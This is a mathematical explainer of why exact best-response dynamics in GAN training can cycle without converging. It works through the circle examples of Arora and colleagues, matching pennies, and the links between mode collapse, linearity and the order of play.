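# Best-response dynamics in GAN training: why optimal players can cycle without converging

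## The GAN game and what a best response is

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a method for training a neural network to produce new samples that resemble a given set of data, such as photographs of faces. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which uses two networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator scores real and generated samples from 0 to 1, where a high score means "probably real". Training adjusts the discriminator to score real data high and generated data low, and adjusts the generator to produce samples that score high.

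Most other generative models minimise a single fixed loss. According to *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, these include the diffusion models and transformers now in wide use. In a GAN, each network's loss function shifts whenever the other network changes. Training is therefore a game, and it can cycle in a way that minimising a fixed loss cannot.

### The payoff

Write θ for the generator's parameters (the numbers that determine what it produces), φ for the discriminator's, and D(x) for the score that the discriminator gives to a sample x. The payoff of Goodfellow and colleagues is

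V(θ, φ) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

where E_data is an average over real samples and E_gen an average over generated ones. The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

The logarithm is a choice, and sometimes an awkward one, since it runs off to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, allow any increasing concave function f in its place and call it the measuring function:

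V(θ, φ) = E_data[f(D(x))] + E_gen[f(1 − D(x))]

Concave means that the graph of f bends downwards or runs straight, so f(t) + f(1 − t) never exceeds 2f(1/2). When the generated samples have the same distribution as the data, the discriminator therefore can't do better than scoring every sample 1/2, which gives a payoff of 2f(1/2). If f is the logarithm, this payoff is −log 4, about −1.39.

The simplest measuring function is f(t) = t, which makes the payoff 1 + E_data[D(x)] − E_gen[D(x)]. The constant 1 affects neither player's choice, so we can drop it. The payoff is then the average score of real samples minus the average score of generated ones. The Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, uses this payoff, as does the circle example in the next section.

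### Each player's best response

A best response is a player's exact optimum when the other player's current choice is held fixed. It depends on the player's capacity, meaning the range of distributions a generator can represent or the range of scoring functions a discriminator can represent.

Take first a discriminator with no limits at all, playing the logarithmic payoff. It can set the score of each x separately. If x has probability p_data(x) in the data and p_g(x) under the generator, its contribution to the payoff is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

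D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this formula. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) interprets D(x) as a probability. If a fair coin decides whether a sample is drawn from the data or from the generator, D(x) is the probability, given the sample x, that it came from the data.

For example, suppose there are two possible outcomes, A and B. The data are half A and half B, while the generator produces A 90% of the time. By the formula, the best discriminator scores A at 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and B at 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Its payoff is about −1.18, better than the −1.39 it would get by scoring everything 1/2.

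If those scores are held fixed, the generator can change only the second term of V, which is smallest when every sample lands where the score is highest. So the generator's best response is to produce B every time. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) proves more generally that, against a fixed continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded space of samples, an unrestricted generator does best by sending all of its random inputs to a top-scoring point. This is because the payoff is linear in the generator's probabilities, and a linear function of probabilities always has a minimum that puts all the probability on one outcome. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) notes this linearity for games with finitely many outcomes.

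In the example, the generator made too few Bs, and its best response is to make only Bs. Against these scores, that lowers the payoff to −2.40, whereas reproducing the data exactly would lower it only to −1.72. Practitioners call it mode collapse when a generator produces only one or a few of the kinds of sample found in the data, and here it is the optimal choice for the generator.

Suppose the generator must choose first, knowing that the discriminator will then reply optimally. The generator's best choice is the minimax solution, which Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) writes as an outer minimisation over the generator and an inner maximisation over the discriminator. For the unrestricted logarithmic game, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the payoff after the optimal reply equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's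 distribution. This divergence measures the gap between the two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The minimax solution therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, whereas a best response to one fixed discriminator need not.

### Equilibria, and a game without a pure one

A pure equilibrium is a pair of single choices (θ⋆, φ⋆) from which neither player gains by changing alone. In symbols, for every θ and φ,

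V(θ⋆, φ) ≤ V(θ⋆, φ⋆) ≤ V(θ, φ⋆)

Each choice is then a best response to the other. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no pair of moves that is an equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player, the matcher, wins a penny from the second if the coins agree and loses a penny to the second if they differ. Let V be the second player's winnings, so V is +1 when the coins differ and −1 when they agree. In each of the four possible pairs, the loser would have won by turning over their own coin, so that pair is not an equilibrium.

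The order of play also matters here. If the matcher commits first, the opponent shows the opposite face and V is +1. This is min max, where the minimiser chooses first and the maximiser replies. If the opponent commits first, the matcher copies and V is −1, which is max min. Going second is never a disadvantage, so max min cannot exceed min max in any zero-sum game. If a pure equilibrium (θ⋆, φ⋆) exists, the two values are equal. The minimiser can keep V from going above V(θ⋆, φ⋆) by choosing θ⋆, and the maximiser can keep it from going below that value by choosing φ⋆, so both orders of play give the same result. Therefore, if min max and max min differ, the game has no pure equilibrium.

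A very simple GAN can reproduce matching pennies. The data are half A and half B, and the payoff uses f(t) = t. The generator can only produce A every time or B every time, and the discriminator can only score A at 1 and B at 0, or the reverse. Real samples have an average score of 1/2 either way. Generated samples all score 1 if the generator has picked the outcome the discriminator favours, and 0 otherwise. The payoff is therefore −1/2 on a match and +1/2 on a mismatch, which is matching pennies with payoffs half as large.

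Randomising restores an equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, the players may choose at random according to fixed probabilities, and neither can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own probabilities. In matching pennies, each player tosses a fair coin, which makes the expected payoff 0 whatever the other does. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that min max and max min are equal in any finite zero-sum game if both players may randomise. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes that all equilibria of such a game have the same payoff, so it does not matter which one the players reach. Neural networks have a continuum of possible parameters, so the finite theorem does not apply directly, but Barnett cites a 1952 theorem of Glicksberg that guarantees a mixed equilibrium when the payoff is continuous and the sets of parameters are closed and bounded.

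A mixed strategy is a random choice among whole generators, each with its own θ. A single generator is a pure strategy, even though it turns random inputs into varied samples.

An approximate equilibrium relaxes the requirement: neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing alone. It can be pure or mixed. (Arora and colleagues define it by comparing both players with a common value, which agrees with this definition up to a factor of two in ε.)

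With more capacity, some available generator may reproduce the data distribution exactly, in which case the game is called realisable. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, record the standard result that a realisable game, in any of the usual GAN forms, has a pure equilibrium made up of that generator and a constant discriminator. For the payoff above, when the generator matches the data, V is the average of f(D(x)) + f(1 − D(x)), which no discriminator can push above 2f(1/2). When the discriminator scores everything 1/2, V equals 2f(1/2) whatever the generator does, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This argument requires both a realisable game and a discriminator that can output the constant 1/2.

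### The best-response procedure

The most direct way to look for an equilibrium is to have the players take turns choosing an exact best response to each other. Arora and colleagues write the procedure as follows.

1. Choose a starting generator θ⁽⁰⁾.
2. In round i, set φ⁽ⁱ⁾ to a discriminator that maximises V(θ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, φ).
3. Set θ⁽ⁱ⁾ to a generator that minimises V(θ, φ⁽ⁱ⁾), and go on to the next round.

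The procedure converges if both parameter sequences, θ⁽ⁱ⁾ and φ⁽ⁱ⁾, have limits. It can fail to converge even if the payoff stays near a fixed value or the generator repeatedly returns to good settings.

Best-response dynamics is an idealisation. Goodfellow and colleagues decided against fully optimising the discriminator in each round because it would take too much computation and, on finite data, cause overfitting. They alternated small gradient steps instead. *The Minimax Principle II* traces the trouble with GAN training to the theory's unrealistic assumption that the optimal discriminator is instantly available for any generator. Best-response dynamics makes that assumption and also assumes that the generator can respond optimally to any discriminator. This makes the idealisation informative, because if the players still fail to converge, poor optimisation cannot be the reason.

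If the payoff is continuous, any limit of the procedure is a pure equilibrium. This is because in every round φ⁽ⁱ⁾ does at least as well against θ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ as any other discriminator, and this inequality still holds in the limit. The same argument applies to the generator. So if a game has no pure equilibrium, the procedure cannot converge from any starting point. In the matching-pennies GAN, for example, the generator produces the outcome the discriminator favours, the discriminator then favours the other outcome, and the cycle repeats forever.

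### Existence, convergence and fidelity

Best responses do not always find a pure equilibrium when one exists. The earlier example with A and B and f(t) = t shows this if the generator can now produce A with any probability and the discriminator can give each outcome any score from 0 to 1. This game is realisable and has a pure equilibrium, in which the generator produces A half the time and the discriminator scores both outcomes 1/2. If the generator starts at 90% A, the discriminator's best response is to score A at 0 and B at 1. The generator then moves to all B, the discriminator reverses its scores, the generator moves to all A, and the cycle repeats. The payoff alternates between +1/2 and −1/2 without settling at its equilibrium value of 0. Even starting at the equilibrium generator does not guarantee convergence, because every discriminator is then a best response, and some of those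 choices start the cycle.

Whether an equilibrium exists is a separate question from whether a given procedure reaches it. An equilibrium can exist even if best responses cycle, and both Arora and colleagues and Zhao warn that their existence results do not guarantee convergence. With neural networks, the payoff is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for swapping min and max, and for global convergence, no longer hold. The convergence argument from Goodfellow and colleagues has the generator move in small steps rather than jump to its optimum.

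Whether an equilibrium reproduces the data depends on the discriminator's capacity. If the discriminator can only give every sample the same score, every generator is in equilibrium with the constant 1/2, and the procedure can stop at once with samples that look nothing like the data. Realistic discriminators are far stronger but still limited. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with p parameters cannot gain more than about ε by distinguishing the true distribution from one that repeats a fixed set of roughly p/ε² real samples, up to logarithmic factors. A generator that had memorised such a set could be in an approximate equilibrium while missing almost all of the data's variety.

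## The circle example with a generator that can make only one point

Appendix C of the 2017 paper by Arora and colleagues contains a GAN small enough to work through by hand, in which best responses never settle. Each sample is a point on a circle, so a single angle specifies it. The real data lie at three angles, 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3 (0°, 120° and 240°), with probability 1/3 each. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs the point at angle θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, φ, and gives a point at angle τ the score

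D_φ(τ) = exp(−10 d(τ, φ)²)

where d(τ, φ) is the angle between τ and φ, measured the short way round, so it is never more than π.

The score is a narrow bump centred on φ, so this discriminator can mark only one small stretch of the circle as real. The score is 1 at φ, 1/2 at a distance of 0.26 radians (15°), and about 0.00002 at π/3 (60°). The data points are 2π/3 apart, so a bump centred on one of them gives the other two a score of about 10⁻¹⁹.

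The payoff is the average score of the real data minus the score of the generated point:

V(θ, φ) = ⅓ [D_φ(0) + D_φ(2π/3) + D_φ(4π/3)] − D_φ(θ)

### Three rounds from θ = 0

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 0, on top of the first data point. The discriminator does best by centring its bump on either of the other two data points, at 2π/3 or 4π/3. The real data then score 1/3 on average and the generated point scores almost nothing, so V is about +1/3. If the bump were centred at 0, the real data would still score 1/3 on average, but the generated point would score 1, so V would be −2/3. If it were centred at π, midway between the other two data points, both would be too far away to score much, and V would be only about 0.00001.

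Only the last term of V depends on θ, and the generator does best by making D_φ(θ) as large as possible, so its unique best response is θ = φ. The generator then jumps to 2π/3, its score rises from almost 0 to 1, and V drops to −2/3. The generator is no longer at the data point at 0, and the discriminator has the same kind of choice as before.

The table follows three rounds in which the discriminator always picks the next data point anticlockwise.

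| Move | θ | φ | Average real score | Generated score | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, discriminator | 0 | 2π/3 | 1/3 | about 0 | +1/3 |
| Round 1, generator | 2π/3 | 2π/3 | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Round 2, discriminator | 2π/3 | 4π/3 | 1/3 | about 0 | +1/3 |
| Round 2, generator | 4π/3 | 4π/3 | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Round 3, discriminator | 4π/3 | 0 | 1/3 | about 0 | +1/3 |
| Round 3, generator | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |

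After round 3 the generator is back where it began. Each move changes V by 1 in the mover's favor, and the opponent's next move reverses the change. The average real score never changes, so the changes in V come entirely from the generated point, which is either under the bump or far away from it.

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) had already seen similar behavior in real training. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, they trained an ordinary GAN on eight clusters arranged in a circle, and the generator rotated from one cluster to another without ever spreading out.

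### Ties decide which points the generator visits

When the generator's point is at 0, the data points at 2π/3 and 4π/3 are mirror images, so the discriminator has two equally good responses. The best-response procedure does not specify which to take, so the route in the table depends on the tie-breaking rule used to produce it.

If the discriminator always chooses the free data point with the smallest angle, it alternates between 0 and 2π/3. The generator follows it and never produces the point at 4π/3. If the discriminator instead chooses between the two free points with equal probability, the generator visits all three points in an irregular order and, in the long run, spends a third of its rounds at each. So whether the generator ever produces a given data point can depend on how the discriminator chooses between free points, which the payoff doesn't determine.

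In exact arithmetic, only the first of these ties is perfect. The discriminator gains by keeping its bump away from the generated point, so the best φ in round 1 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ radians from 2π/3, on the side away from 0. The generator moves exactly there, which leaves it slightly further from 0 than from 4π/3. This makes 0 the better place for the next bump, by about 4 × 10⁻³⁶ in the payoff. The same thing happens in every later round, so with unlimited precision the players would alternate between two data points forever. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, too few to distinguish the two payoffs, so in practice they tie and the rule determines the choice.

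Changing the three points' probabilities from 1/3 each to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 removes the ties. A bump on a free data point now has a payoff equal to that point's probability, so the discriminator always puts its bump on the most common free point. The generator follows, so it alternates between the 0.40 and 0.35 points. Even if it starts at the rarest point, it leaves after one round and never returns. It therefore permanently misses a quarter of the data, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

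Ties of this kind are unusual in game theory's standard random models. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study games in which two players have finitely many choices and the payoffs come from a continuous distribution. Two payoffs are then equal with probability zero, so every choice has exactly one best response and the starting choice determines the whole path. Because there are finitely many choices, the path eventually either stops at a pure equilibrium or enters a longer cycle, and two paths that meet stay together. In the circle game with equal probabilities, however, two runs can both reach θ = 0 and then separate.

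Tie-breaking also matters in fictitious play, where each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) gives an example in which one player has two actions that always tie. If the player always takes the first action, the average of their past play converges to that action. If they choose at random with equal chances, it converges to an even split. Moon also constructs a rule under which the second action's share of past play keeps returning to both 1/2 and 2/3, so it never converges. For certain other zero-sum games, Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can make a player's average converge to a single point.

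### Why the best responses cannot converge

Arora and colleagues prove in Theorem C.1 that the circle game does not converge, whatever the tie-breaking rule and starting angle, including angles between data points. If both players converged, the generated point's score just after the discriminator moves and its score just after the generator moves would have to approach each other. But the first is close to 0 and the second is exactly 1.

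Take any θ. The point directly opposite θ on the circle is within π/3 of some data point, because neighbouring data points are 2π/3 apart. That data point is therefore at least 2π/3 away from θ. If the discriminator centres its bump on it, the real data score at least 1/3 on average and the generated point scores at most 10⁻¹⁹. So the discriminator can always obtain

V ≥ 1/3 − 10⁻¹⁹

and its best response must do at least as well.

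This bounds the payoff, whereas the proof needs a bound on the generated point's score. In principle, the best response could have a high score for the generated point and make up for it with a high score for the real data. To rule this out, note that wherever the bump is, at least two of the three data points are π/3 or more from its centre, so each of those two scores less than 0.000018. The average real score is then at most (1 + 2 × 0.000018)/3, which is less than 1/3 + 0.000013. Since V is the average real score minus the generated score, the discriminator's best response must satisfy

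D_φ(θ) < 0.00002

The generator's best response is θ = φ, which gives a score of exactly 1. In the notation of the procedure, where φ⁽ⁱ⁾ answers θ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ and θ⁽ⁱ⁾ answers φ⁽ⁱ⁾, every round i therefore has

- a score below 0.00002 for the point θ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ under the discriminator φ⁽ⁱ⁾
- a score of 1 for the point θ⁽ⁱ⁾ under the same discriminator.

Now suppose the sequences had limits θ⋆ and φ⋆. Then θ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ and θ⁽ⁱ⁾ would both approach θ⋆. The score changes continuously with both angles, so the score of θ⋆ under φ⋆ would have to be at most 0.00002 and also equal to 1, which is impossible.

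The players never come close to settling. By the same bounds, a score below 0.00002 means a distance of more than 1.04 radians, so the generator jumps by about 60° or more in every round, regardless of its starting point or the tie-breaking rule. Once it is on a data point, it jumps by 120° each round.

The theorem is correct, but the printed proof is shorter and rougher. It uses exp(−10), about 0.00005, where the distance of 2π/3 gives about 10⁻¹⁹. It shows only that the two scores differ by at least 1/4, although they differ by almost 1. It also mixes up its indices, pairing the new generator θ⁽ⁱ⁾ with the old discriminator φ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ where the argument needs the old generator and the new discriminator. From the second round on, this does not change the number, because the generator always ends a round at the same angle as the discriminator and the distance between two angles is the same in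 either direction.

### The logarithmic payoff

Arora and colleagues work out the example for the difference of average scores, and remark without proof that a similar result is possible for the traditional logarithm. It is easy to check, because the logarithm of the bump is simply −10 times the squared distance. The payoff becomes

V(θ, φ) = −(10/3) [d(0, φ)² + d(2π/3, φ)² + d(4π/3, φ)²] + log(1 − D_φ(θ))

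If the bump's centre is x radians from the nearest data point, the other two data points are 2π/3 − x and 2π/3 + x away. When the distances are squared and added, the linear terms in x cancel, and the first part of V is about −29.2 − 10x². It is largest when the bump is centred on a data point, and this maximum is the same for all three data points.

Start again from θ = 0. At either free data point, x is zero and the generated point's score is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the second part of V is practically zero and the total is about −29.2. Exactly on the occupied point, the second part is log 0, or minus infinity. The discriminator might still do well by moving its bump a little to one side. Write s for the generated point's score when the bump is near the occupied point. Then −10x² equals log s, and the payoff is

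−29.2 + log s + log(1 − s)

The best value of s is 1/2, which means moving the bump 0.26 radians away, and it gives a payoff of −29.2 − log 4, or about −30.6. A free data point gives the discriminator a payoff about 1.39 higher, so the cycle begins as before.

This extends to every starting angle, and the proof is simpler than the one for the original payoff. The first part of V never exceeds its value at a data point. The data point furthest from θ achieves that value and makes the second part practically zero. Any best response must match this total, so its score for the generated point is at most about 10⁻¹⁹. The generator then moves to θ = φ, where the score is 1, and the continuity argument again rules out convergence.

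In the logarithmic version, V is minus infinity after the generator's move, so the generator has a best response only if we accept minus infinity as a payoff. Arora and colleagues note that practitioners often avoid such infinities by replacing log t with log(δ + (1 − δ)t) for a small positive δ. With δ = 0.01, the players still make the same moves, and V alternates between about −3.1 and −7.7.

The discriminator also does surprisingly badly. It would get a value of −1.39 by scoring everything 1/2, but this discriminator cannot do that. A bump on one data point gives the other two data points scores so close to zero that the logarithm of each is about −44. Every available reply is therefore poor, and the free data points are just the best of them.

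For that reason, the calculation doesn't show that the logarithm causes cycling with a more sensible discriminator. *Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where it does. The game is the earlier unrestricted one with two outcomes, 0 and 1, but with the logarithmic payoff. If 25% of the data are ones and the generator produces only zeros, the best discriminator gives outcome 1 a score of 1 and outcome 0 a score of about 0.43. The generator therefore switches to producing only ones. The discriminator then gives outcome 0 a score of 1 and outcome 1 a score of 0.2, the generator switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

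### What the generator's limits leave open

The generator in the circle game can't match the data, because its one point always leaves at least two of the three data points uncovered. Wherever it puts that point, the discriminator has a reply that makes V about 1/3, whereas V would be 0 for every φ if the generated distribution equalled the data. Choosing θ in anticipation of the discriminator's best reply wouldn't help either, since that reply gives practically the same V against every θ. The game has no pure equilibrium at which the procedure could stop.

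It isn't clear that stopping would have been an improvement. One reasonable measure of a single-point generator is its average angular distance from the data, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance is smallest, at 4π/9 (about 1.40 radians), when the generator is on any of the three data points, so after its first move the generator is always about as close to the data as a single point can be. Staying at one data point would bring its samples no closer to the data, and over many rounds they would be less varied than if it cycled through all three.

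More capacity probably wouldn't change the generator's replies. By Barnett's result, even an unrestricted generator would put all its probability on a top-scoring point, and φ is the only one here, so it would make the same jump. Arora and colleagues say that the result may not be very surprising, given the generator's limited capacity. They therefore give a second example, in which the generator has three points to place and can reproduce the data exactly.

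## Why a generator with enough capacity still cycles

In the second example of Arora and colleagues, the data are the same three points on the circle, but each player now has three angles to choose. The generator outputs one of the points θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, with probability 1/3 each. The discriminator has a bump at each of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, and its score is their average:

D_φ(τ) = ⅓ [exp(−10 d(τ, φ₁)²) + exp(−10 d(τ, φ₂)²) + exp(−10 d(τ, φ₃)²)]

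The payoff has the same form as before, and the game is realisable because the generator can put one point on each data point. Best responses still cycle if all three generator points start at 0 (Theorem C.2).

### Three points that move as one

The score is an average of three bumps, so the payoff is an average of three contributions, one from each bump, and the discriminator can place each bump independently. When the three generator points coincide, each contribution equals the payoff of the one-point game. The discriminator therefore places each bump where it placed the single bump in that game, at a data point that no generator point occupies.

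With all three generator points at 0, a bump at 2π/3 or 4π/3 contributes 1/3, while a bump at 0 would contribute −2/3. Three bumps can't divide evenly between two places, so one of the free data points gets at least two. Suppose that two bumps go to 2π/3 and one to 4π/3. The point at 2π/3 then scores 2/3 and the point at 4π/3 scores 1/3. Each generator point does best at the highest score, so all three jump to 2π/3, and V falls from +1/3 to −1/3. (If all three bumps had gone to 2π/3, it would score 1 and V would fall to −2/3.)

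The generator points are all at the same data point again, so the next round has the same form. The bumps move to 0 and 4π/3, and all three generator points follow the majority.

The formal proof uses induction and allows for the bumps' tails, which shift each optimum slightly. If the generator points coincide within 0.1 radians of a data point, every bump lands within 0.05 radians of one of the other two data points. The generator points then meet again within 0.1 radians of whichever data point has more bumps. So the generator moves at least 1.89 radians in every round and cannot converge. The printed proof omits a factor of 1/3, which makes one constant wrong. A bump that misses a free data point by 0.05 radians loses about 0.008, not 0.02. This loss is still far more than the tails can make up, so the theorem still holds.

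In the one-point game, the generator had no better position available. Here it could match the data, but after every round it is still about as far from the data as a single point would be.

The theorem covers only one starting position, but starting close to the data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose two generator points are exactly at 0 and 2π/3 and the third is at 4π/3 + 0.1, about 6° from where it should be. Around the first two data points, real and generated samples cancel, so a bump there gains nothing. Around the third, the discriminator does best with a bump about 0.18 radians from the data point, on the side away from the generated point, because the real point then scores higher than the generated one. This is the best place for a bump, so all three go there, giving V ≈ 0.09. All three generator points then jump to the same place, so the nearly perfect generator collapses after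 one round, and the cycle follows.

### The equilibrium that best responses miss

The game has a pure equilibrium at θ = φ = (0, 2π/3, 4π/3), where V = 0. The generator matches the data, so real and generated samples have the same average score wherever the bumps are, and the discriminator cannot gain by moving them. With one bump on each data point, all three data points score 1/3 and every other point on the circle scores less, so the generator cannot gain either. This discriminator cannot give every sample the same score, as the discriminator does in the usual equilibrium of a realisable game, but it is enough that the three data points share the top score.

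Even when the generator matches the data, best responses can move it away. Every discriminator is then a best response, as in the earlier game with outcomes A and B. If the discriminator happens to choose (0, 0, 2π/3), the generator's best response is to move all three of its points to 0, and the cycle begins.

Even if the discriminator keeps one bump on each data point, the generator can also choose among 27 best responses, because each of its three points can go to any of the three data points. Only 6 of these responses use all three data points, so a generator that chose at random would miss at least one 78% of the time. The players would stay put if they moved only when they gained by it, but the best-response procedure doesn't require this.

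Reaching the equilibrium also takes luck. Suppose the generator's points start midway between the data points, at π/3, π and 5π/3. All three data points are then equally good places for a bump. If the players break ties at random, the bumps cover all three data points with probability 6/27. If they do, the generator's points also cover all three with probability 6/27, so the pair reaches the equilibrium in the first round about 5% of the time.

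### Four bumps instead of three

The proof relies on three bumps not dividing evenly between two data points, so an even number might break the cycle. With four bumps and four equally likely generator points, all starting at 0, the bumps can split two and two, so that 2π/3 and 4π/3 both score 1/2. Each generator point does equally well at either place, so the generator points might split two and two as well.

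The generator now covers two data points instead of one. A bump at 0 would contribute 1/3, because a third of the data and none of the generated samples are there, while a bump at 2π/3 or 4π/3 would contribute 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. All four bumps therefore go to 0, all four generator points follow, and after two rounds the game is back where it started.

Six equal generator points can match three equally likely data points, unlike four, but they still cycle. Whenever the generator points sit on data points and leave at least one free, the bumps go only to free data points, because a bump contributes 1/3 only there. The generator points then move only to places with bumps. So in every round they leave every data point they occupied, and those data points are free in the next round. The generator can never cover all three at once, however many points and bumps there are.

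### Why variety earns the generator nothing

A generator with enough capacity still cycles because its payoff against a fixed discriminator is linear in the distribution of its samples. Barnett's result rests on the same linearity, which means that a mixture of samples never does better than the best of them alone. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) point out in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that the average of any fixed function of the generated samples is linear in this way. The payoff therefore stays linear if D(x) is replaced with its logarithm or another measuring function.

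Linearity also explains why the generator is indifferent at the equilibrium. Suppose a generator free to shift its probabilities produces several kinds of sample at an equilibrium. These must all tie for the highest score, or the generator would gain by producing more of the highest-scoring kind. It would therefore score just as well producing only one of them. So the generator has no incentive to keep its samples varied at any such equilibrium, and giving either player more capacity doesn't change that.

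With the logarithmic payoff, the discriminator has only one best response to a generator that matches the data, which is to score every sample in the data 1/2. Ge and colleagues prove that this generator and discriminator form the only equilibrium of the unrestricted game. Their two-outcome example still cycles because the generator's indifference between its strategies is enough to allow cycling.

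The table follows that example, with 25% ones in the data, and starts, as their run does, with a generator that produces 10% ones.

| Move | Ones generated | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, discriminator | 10% | 0.45 | 0.71 | −1.35 |
| Round 1, generator | 100% | 0.45 | 0.71 | −1.93 |
| Round 2, discriminator | 100% | 1 | 0.20 | −0.63 |
| Round 2, generator | 0% | 1 | 0.20 | −∞ |
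| Round 3, discriminator | 0% | 0.43 | 1 | −1.20 |
| Round 3, generator | 100% | 0.43 | 1 | −∞ |

From here rounds 2 and 3 repeat forever. The generator's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data starts at 0.02, jumps to 0.38 and then alternates between 0.10 and 0.38, so the generator never gets as close to the data again as it was before training.

Averaging the generator's output over the cycle doesn't recover the data distribution, because the generator produces ones in half of the rounds and only a quarter of the data are ones. Fictitious play, the remedy that Ge and colleagues propose, brings the average share of ones to 25%.

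The generator overshoots because it responds to a fixed discriminator. If the discriminator replies optimally to each share of ones, the graph of V against that share is a bowl with its lowest point, −1.39, at 25%. If the discriminator is fixed, the graph is a straight line. The line for the discriminator that is optimal at 10% touches the bowl there and slopes down towards more ones, which is the right direction. But a straight line has no lowest point in the middle, so a generator that follows it as far as possible ends up at 100%, where V is −1.93 on the line but −0.63 on the bowl.

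### Mode collapse and the order of play

Arora and colleagues remark in their appendix that the second example closely resembles the mode collapse described in Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. Goodfellow suggests that collapse may come from the order of play. Under min max, the generator does best by matching the data, but under max min it chooses last and can put all its output on the sample the discriminator scores highest. Simultaneous gradient training doesn't clearly favour either order. Goodfellow writes that practitioners hope it will behave like min max, but that it often behaves like max min.

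This account doesn't depend on a particular loss. According to the tutorial, GANs trained to minimise approximations to other divergences also collapse, which we would expect from linearity.

In each best-response round, the generator carries out the inner step of max min, but the discriminator doesn't carry out the outer step, which would require it to account for the generator's reply. In the game of zeros and ones, the generator replies to unequal scores by producing only the outcome with the higher score. The discriminator's best max min choice is therefore to score both outcomes 1/2, which guarantees a payoff of −log 4, the same value as in min max. Every generator distribution is then a best response, including the one that matches the data, so the max min order allows collapse in this game but doesn't force it. The cycle arises because each player responds to the other's latest choice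 as if it were permanent.

Metz and colleagues describe each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards a single point. Their unrolled GAN is a partial test of this explanation because it computes the generator's gradient through several future discriminator updates. If collapse occurs because ordinary updates don't account for the discriminator's response, unrolling should reduce it.

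Metz and colleagues tested unrolling on images made of three handwritten digits, which come in 1,000 combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the ordinary GAN produced 31 combinations on average, and unrolling ten steps raised this to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, unrolling raised the number from 628 to 817. The result supports the explanation, although they note that unrolling may also help by giving the generator extra information, since the discriminator is more often the stronger player.

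### Collapse without cycling

In the circle game, a collapsed generator moves to a different data point in the next round. The tutorial reports that GANs in practice also often move from one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium. But it says complete collapse is rare and partial collapse common, whereas the generator in Theorem C.2 collapses completely in every round. A real generator can also collapse and stay where it is, which never happens under best responses in the circle game.

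Sun and colleagues show how this can happen even with the right order of play. They let an unrestricted discriminator reply optimally to every position of the generator's points, and study how the resulting payoff changes as those points move. With two data points and two generated points, the logarithmic payoff takes only four values. (Sun and colleagues print half of each, because they halve the payoff.)

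| Position of the two generated points | V after the optimal reply |
|---|---|
| One on each data point | −1.39 |
| Both on the same data point | −0.95 |
| One on a data point, one elsewhere | −0.69 |
| Neither on a data point | 0 |

Suppose both generated points are on the first data point. To match the data, one of them has to move to the second data point. V rises from −0.95 to −0.69 as soon as that point leaves, and falls to −1.39 only when it arrives. A generator that moves its points gradually and accepts only changes that lower V therefore stays collapsed.

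Sun and colleagues prove that, with n data points and n generated points, an arrangement is a trap of this kind whenever every generated point sits on a data point and at least two share the same one. There are nⁿ − n! such arrangements. For n = 3 there are 21, which are the incomplete arrangements among the generator's 27 best responses at the circle game's equilibrium. The generator can escape such an arrangement by jumping to a best response, but not by small moves, even though the discriminator replies optimally at every step.

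Sun and colleagues also saw a trap of this kind when they trained a GAN with four-layer networks on two clusters of data, centred at 0 and 4. At iteration 2,800, the generated points were near 0, and the discriminator scored the two centres at about 1/3 and 1, which are the optimal scores against a generator collapsed at 0. The generator eventually escaped, but only after a long delay.

Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2022), in *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators*, found a more lasting form of the problem in a model close to the circle game, where a discriminator built from bump-shaped functions and a set of generated points both take gradient steps. When the data points and generated points are equal in number and weight, surplus generated points can't settle exactly on a data point, because that position is unstable. But if there are not too many, they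 can settle in a stable arrangement around it, within a fixed multiple of the bump width.

Switching to the relativistic pairing loss, which depends on the difference between a generated sample's score and a real sample's score, can remove the traps. Sun and colleagues prove that, with an optimal discriminator, this loss gives a path from any arrangement of generated points to the data along which the payoff never rises. Against a fixed discriminator, however, the payoff is still linear in the generator's distribution, and the best position for each generated point is still where the score is highest. Exact best responses could therefore collapse as before.

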